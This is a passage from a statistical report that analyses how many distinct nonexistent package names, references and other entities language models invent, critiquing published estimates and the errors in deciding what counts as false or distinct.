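| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 |

They ran similar tests on names of human diseases, on keywords from biomedical search and question answering, and on the variety of answers to open-ended prompts. They report that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, and that counting the unseen part changes how the models rank. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo listed more theorems than GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total.

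Only one of the nine ratios for theorems, Qwen's, falls within the headline range. Seven are above 50% and one is below 20%. A model with a low ratio can still mostly repeat theorems it has already mentioned. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the lowest ratio, but its valid answers contain over 460,000 mentions, and by the Good-Turing estimate more than 99.9% of its next mentions would be of theorems already seen (own calculation).

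### Do the totals hold up?

Li and colleagues tested the method by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest contained. The predictions closely matched the actual numbers over 100 random splits. These tests cover values of $t$ from 1 to 3, where theory and experience both suggest that smoothing can work. They don't show that the method works at $t = 100$, which is well above $\ln n$, about 13 for 600,000 requested theorems. Li and colleagues could have tested the longer range on their existing data by using 300 of the 30,000 answers to predict the other 29,700.

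They chose $t = 100$ because the estimates level off at about $t = 80$, which might seem to show that a model's knowledge is nearly exhausted. But the formula produces a plateau for any sample. KnowSum fixes the number of binomial trials, $k$, at 6, 8 or 10, and the weight on singletons is then

$$h_1 = t\left[1 - \left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^k\right].$$

With $k = 8$, this weight is 7.57 at $t = 80$ and 7.65 at $t = 100$, and it cannot exceed 8. The weights on the other counts also approach fixed limits. The estimate would level off in the same way even for a model that could produce infinitely many items.

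The choice of $k$ matters much more at this range than in the validation tests. For the worked sample at $t = 100$, KnowSum's formula predicts 653 new names with $k = 6$, 871 with $k = 8$ and 1,537 with $k = 10$. Li and colleagues choose $k$ for each model by its performance on held-out answers. They report that the choice has fairly little effect on the estimates, which may be true of their theorem data but isn't true of the formula in general.

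A single item can also shift the estimate. With $k = 8$, an item seen three times adds 52 to the estimated total, and an item seen four times subtracts 65. If one of GPT-4o's theorems had come up four times instead of three, GPT-4o's estimated total would have fallen by about 118, nearly as much as its lead of 125 over GPT-3.5 Turbo (own calculations).

Such instability probably explains some impossible results in the published tables. Li and colleagues count theorems in two ways. The narrow count accepts only items with "theorem" in the name, while the broad count also accepts lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar items, so it should be at least as large. But the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 for the narrow count and 203 for the broad one, and those for Gemini 1.5 Flash are 515 and 478. Similarly, the estimates for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only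 1,276 diseases altogether.

The question-answering results have a different problem. Each model answered 340 biomedical questions, and each correct answer credited it with all the keywords attached to that question's source documents. The reported ratios of 0.10 to 0.15, which would mean that the test revealed only about an eighth of each model's relevant knowledge, are close to what the estimator would give if every keyword appeared exactly once. The estimated total would then be the number seen multiplied by $1 + h_1$, and the ratio would be $1/(1+h_1)$ whatever the model knows. At $t = 100$ this is 0.147 for $k = 6$, 0.116 for $k = 8$ and 0.095 for $k = 10$. The last column of the table gives the totals under this assumption (own calculations).

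| Model | $k$ | Keywords seen | Reported total | Total if each appeared once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 2,351 | 19,965 | 20,340 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2,290 | 19,744 | 19,812 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 2,023 | 17,230 | 17,502 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 1,850 | 15,733 | 16,006 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 2,222 | 14,898 | 15,100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 1,928 | 14,270 | 16,680 |
| Llama 3 3B | 8 | 1,653 | 14,199 | 14,301 |
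| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 1,585 | 10,710 | 10,771 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 630 | 6,596 | 6,597 |

Eight of the nine reported totals are within 2% of these figures, and Mistral's matches almost exactly. Either nearly all the keywords must have appeared only once, or the frequency counts must have given about the same totals as if they had, for one model after another. Either way, these ratios mainly reflect the formula's settings. A sample with almost no repeats is consistent with any sufficiently large total, so the data cannot support a figure of 12%.

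The settings also change the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash found more keywords than GPT-3.5 Turbo but has a lower estimated total, because its $k$ is 6 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's is 8. With the same $k$ for both, Gemini would have the higher estimate.

For open-ended prompts, such as naming a possible use for a language model, most ratios were close to 0.23. Li and colleagues suggest that models all tend to express only a modest part of their potential. But they used $k = 6$ for every model in this test, and with that setting, any sample with a power-law tail in which 70–75% of the classes are singletons gives a ratio of 0.22 to 0.24, although the true total is infinite (own calculation). The similar ratios may show that the frequency counts of the models' answers have similar shapes, but they don't show that each model has expressed 23% of a finite set of answers.

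The estimated totals also depend on the prompt and sampling settings. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Changing the temperature doesn't change what a model has learned, so it is safer to read each estimate as the number of entities that a given prompt and settings would produce in a limited number of queries. Experiments give good support for forecasts of two or three times as many queries.

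### Counting the rejected items

KnowSum's second step discards the names that fail its check, which are the ones needed to count invented entities. An evaluator could reverse the filter to keep those names and discard the real ones. The remaining steps would stay the same but would forecast new inventions instead of new knowledge.

There may be many false names to count. Li and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for up to 600,000 theorem names, of which about 17,000 passed verification (own calculation from the published shares). Some of the others may be real theorems missing from the three sources used for verification, and the model may not always have supplied all 20 names requested at a time. Package names would be easier to check than theorem names.

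No published study seems to have predicted how many new false entities a language model would produce with more sampling. Ma and Yang apply their estimator to language models, but only to measure how much the answers to one question vary. *Innovation* (2026) relates the missing mass of a training corpus to the rate of hallucination, not to the number of distinct false entities.

Churilov's published totals allow a rough short-range forecast. They imply that between 948 and 1,938 of the 2,282 pooled names appeared only once ($f_1$). For a new sample a tenth the size of the original, the series depends mostly on $f_1$, and it predicts between about 84 and 194 new invented names in the next 20,000 answers from the same mix of models and prompts (own calculation). For a second sample of the original size, the number of names that appeared twice ($f_2$) has as much weight as $f_1$, and the totals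 barely constrain the forecast. With the full frequency counts, Churilov could narrow the range of 84 to 194 considerably and then test the forecast for about $116 in model fees.

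## How concentrated the invented entities are

If a registry reserved the five most common names in the worked sample, it would block 28% of the invented mentions. If all 300 names were equally common, reserving five would block less than 2%. How much a blocklist helps therefore depends on how unevenly the mentions are spread across the names, which a count of names doesn't measure.

"Invented names recur" can mean that a few names account for a large share of all mentions, that a model gives the same name whenever someone repeats a prompt, or that several models invent the same name. None of these implies the others. For example, a model can give the same name every time it answers a question that almost nobody asks, and five models can invent the same name even if each uses it very rarely.

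### Measuring dominance

The top-k share is the combined share of the k most common names. In the worked sample, it is 28% for the top five, 58% for the top 35 and 78% for the top 100. The measure is easy to understand, but its value depends on the choice of k.

The collision probability avoids that choice. It is the chance that two randomly drawn invented mentions have the same name, or $\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is name $i$'s share of all invented mentions. To estimate it, we count the matching pairs in the sample. If name $i$ appears $X_i$ times among $n$ mentions, the estimate is

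$$\hat C = \sum_i \frac{X_i(X_i-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The worked sample contains 499,500 pairs of mentions, of which 9,772 match, so $\hat C$ is 1.96%. If the mentions are independent, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average at any sample size. Summing the squared observed shares would give 2.05%, which is slightly too high because that method also pairs each mention with itself.

The inverse of the collision probability, called the effective number of names, is about 51 here. Two random mentions match as often as they would if the model had 51 equally common names. This is not a count of the names that matter, since the top five alone supply 84% of the matching pairs. Removing those five from the sample raises the effective number to about 160.

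Ecologists treat this figure as one of a family, the Hill numbers, which M. O. Hill developed in 1973:

$$D_a = \left(\sum_i q_i^a\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

The order $a$ sets how much weight common names get. At order 0, every name counts equally, and the result is richness. At order 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy. Order 2 gives the effective number of 51. Chiu and Chao (2016) explain in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* that a Hill number of $k$ at any order means the population is as diverse, by that measure, as one with $k$ equally common species.

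| Order | Meaning | Raw value in the worked sample | Corrected for unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of names | 300 | at least 660 |
| 1 | $e^H$ | 123 | 172 |
| 2 | Inverse of the collision probability | 49 | 51 |
| Infinite | Inverse of the largest share | 13 | 13 |

The correction at order 0 is Chao1, and the corrections at orders 1 and 2 use formulas from Chiu and Chao. The correction changes the result less at higher orders.

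### Why effective numbers need less data than richness

Two random mentions contain one distinct name if they match and two if they don't, so on average they contain $2 - \sum_i q_i^2$ distinct names. The order-2 effective number therefore depends only on the average number of distinct names in a sample of two, and 1,000 mentions contain many such samples. Richness is the number of distinct names in an infinitely large sample, which can't be collected. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) shows that every Hill number can be calculated from the curve of distinct species against sample size. Hill numbers of low order depend on parts of the curve at sample sizes far larger than the data.

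Squaring the shares also makes rare names nearly irrelevant. Suppose the worked sample missed 360 names, each with a share of one in 2,000. They would make up 18% of future invented mentions but add only 0.009 percentage points to a collision probability of 1.96%. Most of the uncertainty comes from chance variation in how often the common names appear. If mentions are independent, the 95% interval for the effective number runs from about 44 to 61. This interval is for the true effective number, not just a lower bound on it.

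Richness is much harder to estimate than the order-2 number. Haegeman and colleagues constructed three communities, with 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 bacterial species, that fitted the same soil sample equally well. But in a simulated community of a million species, samples of only 100 individuals were enough to estimate the order-2 number well.

Chao1 can also rank populations wrongly. In another simulation, it estimated that one community had almost ten times as many species as a second, when the second actually had 20 times more than the first. An evaluator who compares language models by their effective numbers at least ranks them by a quantity that can be measured from the samples.

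Haegeman and colleagues recommend both order 1 and order 2. For invented names, order 2 looks much safer because the worked sample misses 18% of the total abundance, while their nine real samples missed an estimated 0.1% to 5%. If 5 of those 18 percentage points belonged to a million very rare names instead of 100 moderately rare ones, the order-1 number would rise from 172 to about 272, but the order-2 number would change by only about 0.1%.

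The order-2 number is stable, but it hardly responds to rare names, so a registry cannot use it to tell whether a model has a long tail of them. The registry needs the missing mass for that.

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

The top-k share tends to overstate concentration, a bias that the collision estimate lacks. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally common false names and we collect 1,000 mentions. Any five names have a combined true share of 0.5%. But some names will appear five or six times by chance, so the top five in the sample will make up about 2.4% of the mentions on average. The bias arises because we use the same counts to pick the top names and to measure how common they are.

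How much this matters depends on k. The top five names in the worked sample appeared 40 to 76 times each, far more than any other name, so luck had little to do with their selection. The top 100 include 25 names that appeared only twice, picked arbitrarily from 45 such names. The 100 names account for 78% of the mentions in the sample, but Good-Turing estimates put their future share at only about 70%.

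A simple remedy is to divide the prompts at random into two halves, pick the k most common names in one half, and measure their share of invented mentions in the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. The split should be by prompt because otherwise repeated answers to the same prompt could put the same name in both halves.

On average, the split-sample result slightly underestimates the share held by the true k most common names, because the most common names in one half of the sample may not be the true most common ones. The raw share overestimates it on average, so the two results give a rough range. The split-sample result would be more useful for a registry anyway, because it measures the coverage of a list that someone could draw up.

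### When somebody repeats the prompt

In the repetition test by Spracklen and colleagues, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten repeats of their prompt and 39% in none. Another 15% came back two to nine times and 3% exactly once (own calculation from the published shares). The test covered Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

These results show that many invented names recur when the same prompt is repeated. An attacker who finds a name in one answer therefore has a good chance of finding it again. Repeated answers to one prompt are also far from independent draws over all invented names, which affects every estimator that assumes independence.

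The 43% overstates the share of all possible invented names that are stable, because the test included only names that had already appeared once. Suppose stable names appear in every answer to their prompt and unstable names in only 1% of answers. One run would find all the stable names but only about one in a hundred of the unstable ones. If the names found were split about equally between the two kinds, as they were in the test, the model would have about 100 unstable names for every stable one. The 1% is made up, but any test of this kind will overrepresent stable names.

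A stable name isn't necessarily a common one either. If prompt $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of what users ask, and an answer to it contains name $i$ with probability $r_{ij}$, then the probability of the name appearing in a random response is

$$p_i = \sum_j w_j\,r_{ij}.$$

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often names repeat in answers to selected prompts, $r_{ij}$, but not how often people ask those prompts, $w_j$. If a prompt makes up one in ten million questions, a name that appears in every answer to it has a probability of one in ten million. If a prompt makes up one in a thousand questions, a name that appears in only 1% of the answers to it is 100 times as common.

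Real users also reword their questions, while the test repeated each prompt exactly. Some evidence from outside programming suggests that rewording may not reduce repetition much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended prompts, reports that models sometimes repeat passages word for word even when the prompt is paraphrased. It seems to be unknown whether a reworded prompt produces the same invented package names as often as an exactly repeated one.

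### Names that several models invent

In the older study of 16 models, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. This surprised Spracklen and colleagues because several of the models were close relatives, including four versions of CodeLlama and three of DeepSeek. They conclude that most invented names are specific to one model.

Churilov found considerable overlap among the five models of 2026. For each pair of models he calculated the Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.219, and the lowest value was 0.173, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are from the same model family, were almost as low at 0.176. The highest value was 0.342, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names. Jaccard values can make the overlap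 look smaller than it is. These last two lists averaged about 675 names, so they had roughly half their names in common (own calculation).

The table shows how the mentions divide between the 104 names that all five models invented and the other names. The shares and limits are this report's own calculations from the published totals.

| Models that invented the name | Names | Share of names | Mentions | Share of mentions |
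|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 104 | 4.6% | 2,699 | 42% |
| Exactly four | 128 | 5.6% | at least 512 | at least 8% |
| One to three | 2,050 | 89.8% | at most 3,152 | at most 50% |

The 104 most common names have at least as many mentions as any other 104, so the top-104 share in the pooled sample is at least 42%. Counts for individual names are unpublished, but Churilov divides the 104 names into five groups and gives the total mentions for each. If the mentions were spread as evenly as these totals allow, the order-2 effective number would reach its maximum of about 520, compared with 2,282 names seen (own calculation). The pooled mentions are therefore quite concentrated.

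The 104 names shared by all five models account for 42% of mentions partly because of how they were selected. A name needs at least five mentions in the pool to appear in all five models' answers, so common names were much more likely to make the list. The 42% therefore doesn't show that models mention these names often because they share them. Selection can't account for the whole share, since 104 names with five mentions each would have only 8% of the total, but the same names would probably have a somewhat smaller share in answers to new prompts. To measure that share fairly, one could identify the shared names using half of the prompts and count their mentions in answers to the other half.

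Limited sampling also hides overlap between models. Suppose all five models are equally likely to invent some rare name, which we expect to see 0.5 times in each model's answers. The name has a 39% chance of appearing in any one model's answers, but less than a 1% chance of appearing in all five. When it does appear, it will usually look like the invention of one or two models. A name mentioned only once in the pool can come from only one model, and at least 948 of Churilov's 2,282 names (42%) are of this kind. The 81% in the older study has the same problem, so it overstates how much the models differ.

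For the same reason, two samples from a single model would not have a Jaccard similarity of 1. If we drew a second 1,000 mentions from the population behind the worked sample, we would expect roughly 116 to 142 new names. Assuming the second sample also had about 300 names, the similarity between the two would be only 0.36 to 0.44. Churilov ran each prompt once per model, so his figures lack this baseline. Without a second run of each model, we can't tell whether 0.219 is a small part of the possible overlap or most of it.

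The two studies also can't show whether overlap has grown since 2024, because they collected names differently and tested different numbers of models. A name has more chances to turn up in a second model among 16 models than among five.

### Why models might share names

Churilov suggests two causes for the shared names but tested neither. Models from different companies train on much of the same public text, including tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look like npm packages but exist only inside Ember's main package. All five models treated four such names as packages, mentioning them 148 times in total. Neither cause is specific to one company, so Churilov argues that further training by a single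 provider would not remove the shared names.

Names borrowed from other software ecosystems may be another source. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines invented names for crates, the packages of the Rust language. Among the names that occurred more than ten times, 38.9% clearly came from elsewhere, such as Python or the Windows programming interface. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 8.7% of the distinct false Python names were real npm packages. The gap between the two figures is weak evidence of a difference between the languages, because the Rust figure covers only frequent names and a wider range of sources.

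Some shared names may be near misses for real ones. Of the 104, 54 were one edit (an inserted, deleted or changed character) away from a registered package, and they had 58% of the group's mentions. In the older study, only 13.4% of false Python names were within two edits of a real package. Models might tend to converge on near misses, but registries also now hold millions of names, so many made-up names will be close to one of them by accident. When Churilov allowed two edits, 81 of the 104 names matched, which he considers uninformative. The one-edit figure needs a similar check against random plausible names.

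Deleted packages seem to account for very few of the false names. Spracklen and colleagues expected models to recommend packages that existed when the training data was collected but had since been deleted. They found 12,871 packages that had been removed from PyPI, but only 133 of them were among the 76,489 false Python names.

Much of the overlap may come from the prompts, since all five of Churilov's models answered the same ones. Apart from the Ember names, the shared set contains 12 npm names with only 61 mentions between them. A name is in the set only if all five models produced it, so each has at least five mentions, and 11 of the 12 must have appeared exactly once in each model's roughly 40,000 answers (own calculation). Each of these names most likely came from all five models answering the same prompt. A prompt that describes a tool in distinctive words could easily have this effect,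 because a model can build a plausible package name from those words.

A similar issue arose over *Artificial Hivemind*, which collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the same open-ended prompts. If each model had its own style, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study's measure of homogeneity used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but they attribute much of the original effect to the models answering the same prompt. For package names, one could give each model a different half of the prompts and see how many names still overlap. Names that come from shared training data or a general naming habit should often still overlap,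 while names built from the wording of one prompt mostly should not.

Research on other kinds of error suggests that some overlap would remain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing among three wrong answers is very different from inventing a name, for which the possibilities are almost endless, but the result still gives some reason to expect that better models will not automatically make more varied mistakes.

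Using models from different families may help only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If invented packages behave similarly, a developer who asks a second company's model to confirm a package name gets much weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

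## Errors in deciding what is false and what is distinct

To count the invented names in a sample, somebody has to decide for each mention whether the named thing exists and whether an earlier mention named the same thing. Mistakes in these decisions often create names that appear only once, and estimates of how many names the sample missed depend mainly on the number of names that appear once.

### Deciding whether a package exists

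A model can use a real package correctly and still produce a name that fails a registry lookup. Python code that uses the package PyYAML, for example, contains the line `import yaml`, so a program that looks for a package called `yaml` will wrongly report an invention. Churilov therefore accepts a name that appears only in import statements if a public table of about 1,157 common import names links it to an existing package. If the model's output also includes an instruction to install a package by that name, the name still counts as invented, because the install command would fetch whatever somebody had registered under it.

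Modules such as `os`, `math` and `json` can also be miscounted as inventions, because they come with Python itself and PyPI does not list them. When Djire and colleagues corrected this error, the invented share in Python fell from 32.3% to 24.7% with ordinary random sampling. The largest drop was 9.4 percentage points, for self-revision, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. In Ruby no drop exceeded 2.5 points. In Python, greedy decoding had a lower invented share than self-revision before the correction (27.4% against 28.4%) but a higher one after it (19.3% against 19.0%), although the second gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Churilov looked for the same error in his data and found none.

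The date of the lookup matters too. The first three versions of Churilov's paper checked answers from April 2026 against package lists from 2025, so they counted packages that had appeared in between as inventions. A lookup in November 2026 alone would have missed 25 invented names, because somebody registered them after the models had answered. Version 4 compares each package's creation date with the time of the answer. It also counts a name as invented only if two different lookup methods find nothing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, so that a server error doesn't cause a real package to be counted as an invention.

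Deleted packages are harder to classify. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had belonged to packages that the registries removed as malware. On npm, 13 of these names still have a placeholder, and Churilov counts them as existing. The other ten were on PyPI, where no creation date survives, so he leaves them undecided. Taken literally, the criterion "did not exist when the model named it" would include those ten. But the models probably remembered these names rather than invented them, so a study of why models invent names should leave them out. A defender should still keep them on the blocklist.

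A model can also name a real component but give a version that was never released. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found this among plugins for automated software builds. An attacker may be able to create the missing version, for example by proposing a change to the plugin's public code. The missing version counts as an invented entity if researchers are counting releases, but not if they are counting plugins.

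### Deciding whether two strings are the same name

PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops alike, so `Some_Tool` and `some-tool` are one package. If each spelling appears once, counting them separately turns one name seen twice into two singletons. Suppose this happened to ten of the 45 names seen twice in the worked sample. There would then be 200 singletons and 35 names seen twice, and Chao1, the minimum estimate of the total, would rise from 660 to 881. The rate of invention would not change, because the 20 mentions are invented however we group them.

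Wrongly merging distinct entities lowers the estimate. If an evaluator mistook ten pairs of different singletons for spelling variants, Chao1 would fall from 660 to 522.

Two package names should count as the same only if the registry treats them as the same, because one wrong character is enough for an install command to fetch an attacker's package. A looser rule that treated names one character away from a registered package as misspellings of it would delete 54 of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Using the registry's rule makes little difference in Churilov's data, since spelling variants account for at most seven of the mentions he removed.

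### What Churilov's recheck removed

The recheck reduced the count of invented mentions by 20%, from 7,955 to 6,363, and the count of distinct names by 34%, from 3,445 to 2,282. The table gives the reasons. The totals are this report's own sums of the published figures for each model and registry.

| Reason for removal | Names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction noise, such as file paths and template placeholders | 696 | – | – |
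| Name that the registry would reject | 231 | 305 | 1.3 |
| Package already existed | 161 | 299 | 1.9 |
| Existence undecided | 21 | 75 | 3.6 |
| Import name of a real package | 54 | 906 | 16.8 |
| Spelling variants and others | – | 7 | – |
| Total | 1,163 | 1,592 | |

The two percentages are not comparable, because the 696 pieces of extraction noise were counted among the distinct names but cannot have been among the 7,955 mentions. Apart from import names, the recheck removed only 686 mentions, and each piece of noise would have accounted for at least one. Without the noise, distinct names fell from 2,749 to 2,282, or 17%, slightly less than the fall in mentions.

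Import names account for most of this. A checker that misjudges a popular package repeats the mistake every time a model uses that package, which inflates the rate but adds only one name to the list. The standard-library error has the same effect. In the Python test by Djire and colleagues, it affected about 6,100 of 79,965 mentions (own calculation), but it could add only a few hundred names to the list because Python has only a few hundred standard modules.

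Mistakes scattered across many names distort the count of distinct names more than mistakes repeated on a few. With import names also excluded, the recheck removed 8.6% of the mentions but 15% of the names. At least 157 of the 231 names that a registry would reject, such as strings with spaces, must have appeared exactly once (own calculation).

Scattered errors probably remain among the 2,282 names. Churilov notes that his table of import names misses rarer packages, and that the resulting errors mostly affect names that few models produce. Nobody seems to have done the same check on the 205,474 names that Spracklen and colleagues found.

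The program that extracts names also misses some. Churilov's program, for example, reads only the first name in an install command that lists several Python packages. Missed mentions generally do less harm than false ones, since losing mentions at random only makes the sample smaller.

### The effect of 40 false singletons

Suppose 40 of the 180 singletons in the worked sample are real packages that the checker failed to find. The sample has 19,000 mentions of real packages, so this would happen if the checker missed only one in 475 of them.

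| | With the 40 errors | Without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented share of package mentions | 5.0% | 4.8% | −4% |
| Effective number of names | 51 | 47 | −8% |
| Distinct names seen | 300 | 260 | −13% |
| Missing mass | 18.0% | 14.6% | −19% |
| Chao1 | 660 | 478 | −28% |
| New names in a second sample of equal size (Good-Toulmin) | 116 | 76 | −34% |
| Unseen names according to Chao1 | 360 | 218 | −40% |

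Errors affect the estimate of unseen names most because Chao1 squares the number of singletons. Counting 180 singletons instead of the correct 140 makes that estimate too high by a factor of $(180/140)^2$, or about 1.65.

Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. A misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, making the population look larger than it is. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, work out the effect on a simple estimate that compares two lists, one of them complete and correct. If 81.8% of the entries on the other list are right, the estimate is 1/0.818, or 1.22, times the true number. Chao1 is more sensitive to these errors because it squares the number of entries seen only once.

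A larger sample makes the problem worse. Suppose 4% of the recorded inventions are errors and each error produces a different string. A sample of 100,000 mentions would then contain 4,000 false singletons. If genuine singletons grow as the square root of the sample size, from 140 at about 1,000 mentions, the sample would contain only about 1,400 of them. The estimated missing mass could not fall below 4% at any sample size, even if the model only invented the same ten names.

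Measuring a more accurate model also requires a more accurate checker. If only 1% of package mentions were invented, the checker that misjudges one real mention in 475 would wrongly flag about 42 real mentions for every 200 invented ones. *GhostCite* shows how large this effect can be for references. In reference lists written by language models, about half the entries were false, and 392 of the 400 flagged entries that the researchers checked were false. The researchers then ran the same software on 2.2 million references in published papers, where false ones are rare. It flagged 2,530, of which 1,301 were valid and another 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the flagged references and found that only 739 were wrong.

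### Correcting the number of singletons

Microbiologists count species by sequencing DNA, and a misread sequence can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao distrust the observed singletons altogether and estimate their true number from the species seen two, three and four times:

$$\hat f_1 = \frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3} + 2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3} - \frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right).$$

The first term is a lower bound, found by applying the inequality behind Chao1 one step further up the frequency counts. The second term corrects for the gap between this bound and the true number. The method assumes that errors rarely produce the same false species twice, so that the counts from f2 upwards are reliable.

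In one sample of viral DNA from pig faeces, this correction replaced the 8,025 observed singletons with an estimated 2,831, which reduced the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 species to 10,261. Two earlier methods gave 1,990 and 846,113 species for the same sample, so the choice of correction can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis.

For the worked sample, the formula gives 67.5 + 30 = 97.5 singletons and a Chao1 of 323. If 40 singletons are false, the correct figures are 140 and 478, so the formula removes too many singletons. It could also remove genuine names from a sample with no errors. The endless-tail model described earlier predicts almost the same frequency counts as the worked sample, with 180 genuine singletons, which the formula would cut to about 93. In Chiu and Chao's tests on simulated populations of 2,000 species, the method gave too few singletons when the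 sample was small and the frequencies were very uneven, conditions that are likely in samples of invented names.

Other, cruder remedies delete some or all of the singletons. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* reports that, of two common programs for cleaning sequence data, DADA2 deletes all singletons and Deblur keeps them. On the worked sample, deleting them would leave 120 names and a missing mass of zero, while keeping them would leave Chao1 at 660. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* uses Chiu and Chao's estimate to decide how many singletons to delete at random, but adjusts the method because sparse data could give a negative number.

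For package names, checking the singletons directly is better. Looking up 180 names again takes minutes, and a person can read the answer in which each one appeared. The names seen twice should be checked too, since Chao1 also depends on them. If there are too many singletons to check, a random sample is enough. Checking 50 of the 180 would estimate the number of genuine ones with a standard error of about nine.

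### Entities without a registry

Packages are harder to check for some languages than for others. Go programmers install packages by web address, and in *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted a package as real if its address responded. They concede that some packages can be installed even though their addresses don't respond.

References have several parts, and a model may get only some of them right. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) scores the parts of generated references separately and finds that every model does worst on authors. *GhostCite* compares only titles and accepts a match of more than 90%, so a real title with the wrong author passes. This rule is reasonable for counting invented entities, since the article exists and the model has misdescribed it. Requiring every field to match would give a much higher count. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in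 Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 false references in papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. All 100 had errors in several fields, but only 66 were complete fabrications.

Court cases raise the same difficulty. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) distinguishes a citation that matches no case from one that combines the name of one real case with the volume and page number of another. The second kind of citation is false but does not involve an invented case.

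It is also less clear when two false references are the same. A model may give a nonexistent article a different year or second author each time. Each version is a singleton if we compare whole references, but all the versions are mentions of one entity if we compare titles. Researchers cannot check a registry to decide which versions are the same, so they have to choose a rule, and any estimate of the total depends on it.

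For web addresses, the estimate can depend heavily on whether full addresses or domains are counted. For Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks gave two small models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. The answers contained 809,455 different nonexistent addresses, which the researchers reduced to about 250,000 unregistered domains. But their breakdown puts only 10.8% of the addresses, or about 87,600, on unregistered domains. The rest are invented pages or subdomains of domains that already have owners. If the breakdown is right, an attacker could register at most about 87,600 of the invented domains. Domains otherwise suit these methods well, because official registries show which ones exist.

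Several recent studies count false references and court cases, but mostly in units that don't help estimate how many distinct false entities a model can invent. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that nearly 300 papers at three computational linguistics conferences had at least one false reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education research and confirmed that 30 were false, across 14 papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the number of false references from the excess of references that match no known work. This method can correct for gaps in the databases, but it doesn't identify which references are false, so it can't produce a list of distinct ones.

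*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) counted at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 court decisions. In 54 of those decisions the court did not name the nonexistent cases, so nobody can tell how often the same one came up. The largest collection, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Each entry is a court decision that can involve many invented cases, and the entry for *Mata v. Avianca* records ten.

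Courts and journals also cannot always tell where a false citation came from. In 29 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the court did not establish that AI was responsible. *GhostCite* found an untraceable reference in a security paper from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. It also found one reference with the same wrong title in 16 papers, which may have copied it from one another.

None of these studies seems to have published frequency counts. The most promising data are the 166,876 false references that the 13 models in *GhostCite* generated, about 26 times as many as Churilov's invented package mentions (own calculation). Grouping these references by title would give f1 and f2 for each model. At the 2% error rate found in the manual check, about 3,300 of the references would be real works or other sources that the software failed to recognise (own calculation), and many of those could be singletons,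 so it would be worth checking a sample of the singletons by hand. It would also be worth publishing the counts both for exact titles and for titles that match by more than 90%.

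## Whether model outputs behave like a random sample

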